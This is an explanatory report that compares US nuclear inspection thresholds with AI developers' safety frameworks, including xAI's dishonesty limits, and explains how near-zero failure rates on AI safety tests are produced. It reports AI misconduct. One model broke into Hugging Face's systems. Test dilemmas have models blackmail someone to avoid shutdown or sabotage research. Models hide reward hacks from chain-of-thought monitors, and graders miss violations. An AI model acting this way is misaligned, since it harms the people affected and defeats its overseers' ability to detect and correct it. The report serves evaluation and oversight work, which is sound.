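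If the limits are loose enough, even a sizeable error will leave a plant in Green. The low yield of reviews may therefore reflect loose limits as well as accurate data. Counts can be disputed, as when the NRC's contractors found more safety system failures than the plants had reported.

The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a Green finding. Inspectors will generally need to show an actual effect on the plant. For example, if a pump has less spare capacity than its design requires but can still do its job, this would normally be a minor issue, which the plant must correct but which does not count as a finding. The NRC expected that many findings it now rates Green might become minor. The number of Green findings will probably fall for this reason alone, so a fall after 2026 will not be evidence of safer plants.

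### The arguments for and against fewer inspections

The NRC mainly argues that plants have improved much more than inspection hours have fallen. The standard programme took 2,165 hours a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the cuts, a fall of only 7 per cent. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, saying the changes "right-size our oversight program". The agency was also under political pressure, because President Trump had directed it in a 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens.

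Crowell called the comparison of hours somewhat misleading, because inspections had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012. The staff's plan would cut hours by almost half from that peak. Much of the improvement happened while inspectors were spending more time at plants, though this does not prove that the inspections caused it. King acknowledges that the trends cannot show exactly how many hours are needed.

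The NRC also argued that some inspections find little. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, quotes NRC official Jeremy Groom as saying that the programmes for security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "don't yield a lot of findings" because plants run them well. But inspections can also find little because plants prepare for them or because inspectors look in the wrong place.

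The dispute over team inspections of how plants find and correct their own problems was about whether a lack of White findings meant the teams were unnecessary. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for this subject, more than under any other. Twelve were White, none of them from the team inspections. The staff concluded that inspectors based at the plant could take over the work. Crowell replied that the teams were meant to judge whether a plant's system for correcting problems worked, and that a working system should prevent White findings. GAO had linked weaknesses in those systems to poor performance, so there is a good case for the commissioners' decision to keep the teams. The teams will be smaller and come every three years instead of every two.

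Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, makes a similar case for engineering inspections. These inspections are meant to discover how close equipment is to failing, so most of their findings have low significance. Marzano and Crowell both wanted them to remain annual until the NRC had reviewed the new version, but the final decision went against them.

The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing some hidden faults and noticing early signs of decline later. Critics outside the agency were more worried about its independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the changes with the situation in Japan before the Fukushima disaster, when the government let the operator largely police itself. Stephen Burns, another former commissioner, told Nilsen that a reduction was not "evil" in itself but that the NRC had to check whether it had done the right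 thing. An anonymous NRC employee said inspectors had found significant safety problems that plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

### What has happened since

The new procedures took effect on 1 July 2026. The commissioners also approved changes to the mock attacks that test plants' security. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028 and will instead observe while plants run them.

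The industry has asked the NRC to abolish two indicators, the one for scrams with complications and the risk-based index of safety systems. According to Benney, the agency acknowledged receiving both requests in April.

The NRC also grades its own oversight by colour. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that 12 of 17 measures were Green, two Yellow and three Red. One Red measure was completion of the baseline inspections, which a government shutdown had interrupted. The NRC did not see this as a sign of decline and expected the measure to return to Green in 2026. That is plausible, but the inspections will also be easier to complete now that there are fewer of them.

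Staff losses may make it harder for the NRC to reverse the cuts. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that, according to Crowell, the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

It is too early to judge the effect on safety. Suppose US plants average ten accident precursors a year and the true rate rises by half. A year with 15 precursors would be weak evidence of the rise, because about one year in 12 would have at least that many even at the old rate. The NRC plans to complete a review in December 2028, after two and a half years. Over that period, the same rise would produce about 37 precursors instead of 25, and at the old rate there would be less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing that many.

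The review will be harder because every plant changed at once. If the NRC had started with half of them, it could have compared the two groups. The commissioners said they could increase inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance", but they did not define one in their decision. Crowell had asked the staff to list by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and which results would show harm. Without such a list, the NRC could explain away bad results one at a time.

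### WANO's goals and limits that tighten

WANO, the nuclear operators' association, sets long-term goals for some of its indicators, with one value that every reactor should reach and a more demanding one for the industry as a whole. It can set goals that many reactors miss, because missing one does not trigger a regulator's inspection. At the 2025 workshop, industry representatives and NRC staff agreed that the industry uses its own indicators to pursue excellence, while the NRC uses its indicators to monitor compliance.

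Goals like these can still distinguish between plants that are all comfortably Green. But they can also put pressure on managers even without fines, as Network Rail's league table did. A regulator that attached penalties to WANO's figures would give plants new reasons to manipulate them. The regulator's definitions may also differ from WANO's. Before 2006, for example, the NRC and WANO had different ways of measuring how long safety systems were unavailable.

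The NRC could instead recalculate its limits every few years from recent results. If reactors now average half a scram per 7,000 hours, about 91 per cent would have no more than one in that time and 99 per cent no more than two. A limit set so that at least 95 per cent of reactors meet it would therefore be two instead of three.

If a limit is tightened automatically so that it always excludes the worst 5 per cent, some plants will fail however safe the industry becomes. Automatic tightening also creates a ratchet effect, in which good results lead to stricter limits and so give plants a reason to avoid doing too well. This incentive is weak when the limit depends on about 95 reactors, because one reactor's results hardly affect it, but much stronger when each plant's limit depends on its own past results.

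One solution is to set two limits. The outer one would be based on calculated risk, stay fixed and carry penalties. The inner one would be adjusted to recent performance and lead only to questions from an inspector. This resembles the NRC's 2025 idea of using some indicators to direct inspectors instead of moving plants between columns. Because a plant would lose little by crossing the inner limit, it would have less reason to hide events.

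When the NRC introduced its risk-based index of safety systems, it warned the industry that some plants would move from Green to White because of the change (NRC, 2006). To prevent confusion, a regulator can publish the old and new results side by side for a year. If only the new result turns White, the cause is probably the more sensitive measure rather than a decline in the plant's safety.

### Keep, tighten or retire

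A reviewer should look at the values behind the colours before deciding what to do with an indicator that everyone passes.

| What the review finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Plants all pass, but their values differ by more than chance would explain | Tighten the limit |
| Nearly every value is zero, and no independent record confirms it | Audit the reports before changing anything |
| Nearly every value is zero, and independent records agree | Replace it with a more frequent measure, such as tests of the same safeguard |
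| Plants pass because the indicator makes them do something useful | Keep it |
| A plant that passed turns out to have been in danger | Add a measure or inspection that would have found the problem |
| Another indicator would prompt the same response to the same events | Consider retiring it |

The indicator for drill participation may belong in the fourth row, because some sites might hold fewer drills without it.

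Whether to abolish the indicator for scrams with complications is harder to decide. Riti argues that it overlaps with the main scram indicator and adds nothing to what the NRC learns from its inspectors, who follow up every unplanned scram. Its limit also does not come from a risk model. These are good reasons to think that abolishing it would change the NRC's response very little.

The NRC tested the indicator on scrams from 2003 to 2006 before adopting it. Where there was enough information, it identified every scram that the agency had classed as an accident precursor or had sent a special inspection team to investigate. The main scram indicator cannot do this because it weights all scrams equally. The tested indicator helps the public see which plants have had the more serious events, though it does not warn of trouble in advance.

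The NRC could test Riti's claim before deciding. For two years, plants would continue to report complicated scrams, but the results would not affect their column. The NRC would then check whether the indicator had identified any plant that the other indicators and the inspectors had missed. If it had not, the NRC could retire it with little risk.

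## Judging the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set their own limits, for models that may be only a few months old, whereas the NRC sets limits for plants it does not own and can check those limits against 25 years of records.

AI developers publish their safety limits in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a company lists dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what it will do if a result passes a limit. The company might add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or stop training it. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) names three main examples: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024.

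### Measuring the danger and the safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from risk management in older industries. A key risk indicator measures the source of a danger, such as a model's score on a test of virology skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests they block. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a paired threshold, set high enough to keep the remaining risk within what the company has decided to accept.

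A requirement that safeguards stop a fixed share of attempted attacks becomes more lenient as models become more capable. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and one in 100 would succeed without safeguards, making two attacks a year. If the company will accept no more than one attack in ten years, its safeguards must stop 95 per cent of the attempts. Now suppose one in 20 would succeed with the next model without safeguards. The same safeguards would let through one attack every two years, and the company would need to stop 99 per cent of attempts to return to the risk it accepted.

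### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no published safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In August it published a model card for Grok 4 and a risk management framework, both dated the 20th.

In its safety framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. In December, xAI (2025) kept both limits in a new version written to comply with California's law on frontier AI.

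### What MASK measures

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from knowledge, because a model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance is not lying. The test asks about the same fact in different ways. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. Others ask neutrally, to find out what the model "believes", meaning what it consistently answers without pressure. A second AI model identifies what each answer asserts. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

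The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. Suppose someone asks the model to write a press statement for a politician who wants to show that poverty has almost vanished, and the model writes that the rate was below 5 per cent. The model has lied if it gives a rate above 5 per cent whenever someone asks neutrally.

Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief. A model that lied on 49 questions out of 100, dodged 40 and told the truth on 11 would meet xAI's limit. None of the leading models Ren and colleagues compared was plainly honest more than 46 per cent of the time.

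The grading is also imperfect. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result in 86.4 per cent of cases. Some of the errors probably cancel out, but a score one or two points below the limit is weak evidence that the true rate is below it.

### What a limit of one in two can detect

Ren and colleagues list the lie rates of ten models, from 26.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Eight of the ten were already below 50 per cent five months before xAI chose that figure as its limit. The limit was therefore lenient by industry standards, though Grok 2 would have exceeded it. A model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate could have lied nearly twice as often and still passed.

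The table shows the results for models that xAI released while the limit was in force, and for Grok 4, which was already on sale. Most of the figures come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The figure for Grok 4 Fast comes from Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
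|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

The framework and Grok 4's score have the same date, so xAI probably knew when it chose the limit that its main model would pass.

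Chance affects a MASK score much less than it does a nuclear plant's scram count. With 1,000 questions, it moves the score by only about three percentage points either way. A model with an underlying lie rate of 45 per cent would pass more than 99 times in 100, and one with 55 per cent would fail as often. xAI could have set a much stricter limit, or a limit on how much worse a new model may score than the last one, without causing many false alarms.

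Grok 4.1 would have exceeded a limit on decline from one model to the next. Its lie rate in reasoning mode was six percentage points higher than Grok 4's, a gap that chance would rarely produce. xAI writes in the model card that honesty training lowers Grok 4.1's lie rate. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but the card's table shows that Grok 4 lied less.

Results also worsened on tests for which xAI had set no limit. Sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, rose from 7 per cent in Grok 4 to 19 per cent in Grok 4.1's reasoning mode and 23 per cent in its non-reasoning mode. Hidden instructions meant to take over a model while it used software tools succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Grok 4 and 33 per cent against Grok 4.20. xAI had said in both versions of its framework that it planned to add limits for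 more tests.

### The model that exceeded the limit

The model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, is dated six days after the framework. xAI released the model even though its dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent was far above the limit.

xAI gave reasons. It suggested that the high rate might come partly from safety training that taught the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent. It did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so it judged that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The model was also weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill that xAI ran.

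These considerations are sensible, because a coding model rarely has to write press statements and a less capable model can do less damage. But the framework's limit made no exception for coding models or weaker ones, and the model card does not mention the limit. The card also says customers can use the model for general chat. Dishonesty matters in coding too, since a model might report that a program passed its tests when it had not. xAI ran MASK without the tools a coding model normally uses, so the score does not show how often this would happen.

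When a nuclear plant exceeds a limit, its managers can also explain why the result is less serious than it looks, but they have to persuade the NRC. xAI, which wanted to release the model, decided for itself whether its explanation was good enough.

### Whether MASK was the right test

xAI used MASK as an indicator for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It argued that such scenarios are speculative and hard to specify, so it would measure tendencies that could make them worse, such as lying. It also pointed out that larger models may know more without being more honest. It gave no reason for drawing the line at half.

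A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, replies that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. The prompt encourages most of the lies in MASK, so a model that writes a false press statement may just be doing what the user wants. A model with hidden aims would have good reason to answer honestly in a test, so that people would trust it. xAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

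The critics have the stronger argument. MASK is useful because people can use a model that lies on request to deceive others. But as an indicator of whether people could lose control of a model, it has the same weakness as the injury rate at Texas City, which measured real harm, but harm that had different causes from an explosion.

xAI also relies on the fact that Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, where anyone can point out bad behaviour. This can reveal problems that no test covers, but only after release, and it doesn't cover private conversations.

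### The limit on weapons questions

The limit of 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions is closer to the danger it is meant to control. In Campos and colleagues' terms, it is a limit on a control indicator. xAI filters users' questions for material that could help with biological or chemical weapons, and the Grok 4.1 model card reports how often the filter misses such a question.

| Type of question | Missed when asked directly | Missed when the user tries to trick the filter |
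|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The filter meets the 5 per cent limit for direct questions but misses well over 5 per cent of attempts to trick it. The framework does not specify which kind of question the limit covers. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so the whole system probably answers fewer questions than the filter misses. But the card does not give a figure for the whole system, so readers cannot tell whether xAI would meet its limit against someone trying to get round the filter, as a person who wants to build a weapon is likely to do more than once.

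The limit also doesn't vary with the model's knowledge. On a text-only version of a virology test where human experts score 22 per cent, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 29 per cent and Grok 4 scored at least 60 per cent. An answer from Grok 4 could be more useful to an attacker, yet the framework allowed both models to answer at the same rate.

### A new test and no numerical limit

In the system card for Grok 4.20, xAI describes its test as a "modified version" of MASK but does not explain the change. It compares the model's score of 27 per cent with 43 per cent for Grok 4, which is Grok 4's score on the original test. Either the change made no difference to Grok 4's score, or xAI compared results from two different tests. Grok 4.20 can also run as several cooperating copies. xAI gave no MASK result for this mode because the test interferes with the copies' instructions, so it released the mode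 without a score for one of its two numerical conditions.

In June 2026, xAI replaced the framework with a version that contains no numerical limit (xAI, 2026). xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The document does not mention the earlier limits or explain why xAI removed them.

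The next two model cards use a test called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent and calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, gives a rate of 1.90 per cent.

There is a good argument for the new grading rule. Ren and colleagues wrote their prompts so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not check each answer for an intention to mislead. If a user asks a model to play a boastful salesman, the model may make false claims without intending to mislead, and the user may know it is acting. However, the rule requires a grader to decide when role-play is obvious, and a lenient grader could excuse many lies.

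The dishonesty rate fell from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent between April and July, but it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from changes to the model and how much from changes to the grading. xAI could have shown this by also running the old test on the new models, just as a regulator can publish old and new indicators side by side. The old limit of 50 per cent would also be useless on the new scale, since Grok 4.6 could lie 26 times as often without reaching it.

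The card for Grok 4.6 also states that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June framework gives no value for any such threshold. xAI may have unpublished figures, but without them nobody outside the company can check the claim or see how close the model came to the thresholds.

### Limits in words

The other large developers have long relied mainly on descriptions. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI called a capability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No single test score corresponds to this, so OpenAI's staff have to judge whether the evidence as a whole fits the description.

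This limit affected what OpenAI did in 2026. In July, while trying to complete a task, one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the work could meet stricter security rules.

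According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also imposed a two-week pause on part of its training of models for release and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The new security rules caused significant costs and delays. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back.

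OpenAI acted when Astra might have crossed the limit, and the decision delayed its work and cost it money. xAI's numerical limit did not stop a model that had clearly crossed it. A precise number is easier for outsiders to check, but it does not make a company obey. It is also hard to say how much OpenAI's limit contributed to its decision, because OpenAI might have paused the work after the Hugging Face break-in anyway.

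Google DeepMind's framework also describes dangerous capabilities in words, but its tests have alert thresholds, set so that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level. This is similar to a pair of nuclear limits in which crossing the inner one leads to questions and crossing the outer one requires action. The usefulness of the alert depends on how far below the dangerous level it is set, because a new model can be much more capable than the last.

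### When a test can no longer rule out a danger

Developers often use tests to rule out a danger. If a model cannot answer basic questions about viruses, it is unlikely to be much help in making one. But a high score does not establish that the model is dangerous, because one that answers nearly everything correctly may still be unable to guide someone through months of laboratory work.

Several of xAI's tests have reached this point. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where the human baseline is 61 per cent, its main models scored 87 per cent in August 2025, 87 per cent in November, and 90 or 91 per cent in the three model cards of 2026. The scores have barely changed, so they are little help in judging whether the newer models are more dangerous. They resemble nuclear indicators that stay Green everywhere, but here nearly every model is at the bad end of the scale.

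A company in this position can find a harder test or assume the danger is real. Anthropic assumed the danger was real when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out serious help with weapons for its earlier models but could not do so for this one. It released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards its policy required for models above the limit, but said it had not established that the model was above it. xAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it added filters for weapons questions because of Grok 4's scores.

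A company can easily assume the danger is real if it already has the safeguards. That assumption is much harder to accept when the next level would require a halt, which gives the company a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

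Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept. Without such a figure, nobody can work out how strong the safeguards need to be, as in the example of 200 would-be attackers.

Campos is an author of both this study and the work on key risk and control indicators, so the low scores partly show how far the companies are from one group's view of good practice. The study also grades the written frameworks, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignores. For example, xAI's explicit limit on dishonesty would look better in a written framework than it did in use.

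### Europe's demand for a safety margin

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign its safety chapter to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the chance that a model becomes more capable after the test (for example, because someone gives it better tools), that the test missed some of its capabilities, and that people find ways around the safeguards.

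The code does not set the size of the margin. If xAI had required models to stay five points below its limit on MASK, to allow for chance and grading errors, the effective limit would have been 45 per cent. Grok 4 would have passed with 43 per cent, but Grok 4 Fast and both modes of Grok 4.1 would have failed.

xAI's June 2026 framework adopts the code's vocabulary, including "appropriate safety margins". But it doesn't say what the margins are or what limits they apply to. The developer could honestly apply a wide margin, a narrow one or none, and the published text would be the same.

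### Who sets the limits and who can change them

The table puts the same questions to each limit, with the NRC's scram limit for comparison.

| Limit | What worsening would it catch? | Who set it? | Can the company it applies to change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC: three scrams per 7,000 hours | A fourfold rise, in about one year out of seven | The regulator, with industry data | No |
| xAI, 2025: lies on fewer than half of MASK questions | Any clear rise past half, but no rise below it | xAI | Yes, and it had dropped the limit by June 2026 |
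| xAI, 2026: overall judgement | Impossible to tell from outside | xAI, in terms taken from the EU code | Yes |
| OpenAI: "Critical" capability | A jump to a new kind of danger, if staff recognise it | OpenAI | Yes, and it is rewriting the framework |
| Google DeepMind: alert before a dangerous level | A rise past the alert, if the tests are realistic | Google DeepMind | Yes |

According to The AI Downside, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge their own compliance. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. It can argue that holding back alone would not make the world much safer. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could allow them all to lower their requirements.

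Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is revising its framework as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds. OpenAI says the revision is part of a general tightening, and its recent pauses support that. Still, a company that rewrites a limit just as its product reaches it should publish the old and new wording and its reasons for the change.

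Outsiders have begun to influence the thresholds. In August 2025, xAI's framework focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By December, it had adopted the definition in California's law, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and to give a reason when they make an important change. This gives companies an incentive to avoid numerical limits, because it is much harder to show that they have broken a vaguer promise. A dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent plainly breaks a promise to stay below 50 per cent, but it may not clearly break a promise to use overall judgement. There is no evidence that xAI dropped its numbers for this reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter beyond the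 state.

A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies, rather than the companies, define levels of hazard for AI, as the US Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. The agencies would face the same shortage of good tests as the companies do, so their limits might be no more accurate, but an AI company could not loosen them on its own to release a product.

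### Whether early limits have to be provisional

Developers reply that nobody yet knows enough to set these limits permanently. In The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Similarly, xAI says it cannot fully predict the many uses of its models.

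This reply is fair, because a reactor does the same job for decades. The NRC could calculate how much ten extra scrams would add to the risk of core damage, but no one can make a comparable calculation for ten extra lies on MASK. The NRC also revised some of its early limits once it had more records from the plants.

But the need to revise thresholds doesn't justify every revision. The NRC published the data and reasoning behind its changes, so others could object. xAI said in August and again in December 2025 that it planned to add more thresholds, but six months later it published a framework with none. A limit can also stay in place after the uncertainty that made it acceptable has been resolved, as the NRC's 80 per cent for drill participation has done for more than 25 years.

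A company could guard against both problems by setting the later, stricter limit at the start. For example, xAI could have accepted a dishonesty rate of 50 per cent for six months and 40 per cent after that, with the same test and grading throughout. Grok 4's 43 per cent would have passed in August 2025, but a model with that score could not have been released the following spring. Grok 4.20 scored 27 per cent, but xAI had changed the test, so it is unclear whether the model would have met the stricter limit on the original one.

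## Reading near-zero failure rates on AI safety tests

In the summer of 2026, xAI published dishonesty rates of 0.67 and 1.90 per cent, which would satisfy almost any limit. Other developers report rates close to zero for other kinds of failure. Readers need to know how developers produce these figures in order to judge them. Developers usually give the model a set of prompts, have a grader (often another AI model) decide which responses are failures, and divide the number of failures by the number of trials.

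### Prompts, graders and trials

A model with a reported failure rate of "0.0%" may still have failed some trials, because any rate below 0.05% rounds to 0.0%. For example, four failures in 10,000 trials would be reported as 0.0%. If there were no failures in n trials, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the true failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million similar requests |
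|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 14,000 | 0.02% | About 210 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

One published test was as large as the one in the last row. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and had five of its models each write a new final reply. One of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded all the replies for 19 kinds of failure. If a model had shown no failures of one kind, its true rate for that kind could still have been 3 in 100,000. Google is adding its Gemini technology to services with more than a billion users, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. If a billion people each sent one request a day to a model with that failure rate, it would fail 30,000 times a day.

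The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reports a near-zero rate on a test of how often a model can follow an instruction about its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For example, a model might be told to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is good because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to hide a bad plan there. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports scores of 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking when the reasoning is 10,000 characters long.

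The full test has over 14,000 tasks. If each model had attempted 14,000, the scores would correspond to 42 and 28 successes, and two equally able models would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. If only 1,000 tasks led to reasoning of that length, the scores would correspond to three and two successes, which is no evidence of a difference. Even a score of zero on 14,000 tasks would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about one in 4,700.

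The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If one ordinary chat in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a sample of 100,000 chats would contain about ten such requests. Even if the model refused all ten, it could still answer up to 26 per cent of such requests in the long run. Repeating prompts doesn't solve this problem, because a developer that runs 100 prompts ten times each has 1,000 trials but only 100 different situations. The bound for a new prompt is therefore closer to 3 per cent than to 0.3 per cent.

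If a grader misses a share m of the failures, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × (1 − m)). Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The grader missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. At those miss rates, 1,000 trials without a recorded failure would give a bound of 0.37 or 0.61 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

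OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records behind those two percentages. The difference would be clear with 100 records, but with ten it would be about two misses against five, which could easily be luck. The institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. The same concern applies to the WildChat test, in which an OpenAI model graded its own replies and those of four other OpenAI models.

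Some published results contain no failure rate. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a statement in Google's model card that the results of its red team, whose members try to provoke failures, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google's safety report is longer, at 217 pages, but thezvi often could not tell what its scores meant. The report also switched between two older models when making comparisons, always in the new model's favour.

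### Training close to the test

Even with a good grader and thousands of trials, a developer can reach a zero failure rate by training the model on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this training on Anthropic's Claude models. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would help it reach its goal. In one, the model reads emails revealing that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. It fails if it blackmails him. In the others, the misconduct is sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

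Claude Sonnet 4 failed 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then trained versions of it on different sets of examples. They measured the size of each set in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Failure rate on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
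| More of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. The AI faced no dilemma itself and took no action.

The researchers also ran a broader automated audit that they had not used to produce the training examples. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audit, although it scored no better on the original test than the model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. A system card that gave only the test scores would have made the two models look equally safe.

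A nuclear site has the same problem when it coaches one team for its scored emergency drills. The team does improve, but its score no longer shows how well everyone else would perform. Kutasov and colleagues call training AI models this way risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still consider it sensible for fixing a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick.

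Results from Anthropic's released models are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

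Broad training does not always work. To make the advice examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the failure rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

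Kutasov and colleagues used the test to compare many sets of examples, so the score of 1 per cent may make the best-scoring set look better than it is. The audit is better evidence that the advice worked, but all of the evidence comes from one company, mostly from work on its smaller models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the dilemmas, but the researchers say this does not guarantee safe behaviour in other situations.

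### Penalising the visible sign

Developers also read a model's chain of thought to look for misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers. If the shortcut appears in the chain of thought, a monitor can flag it.

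*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

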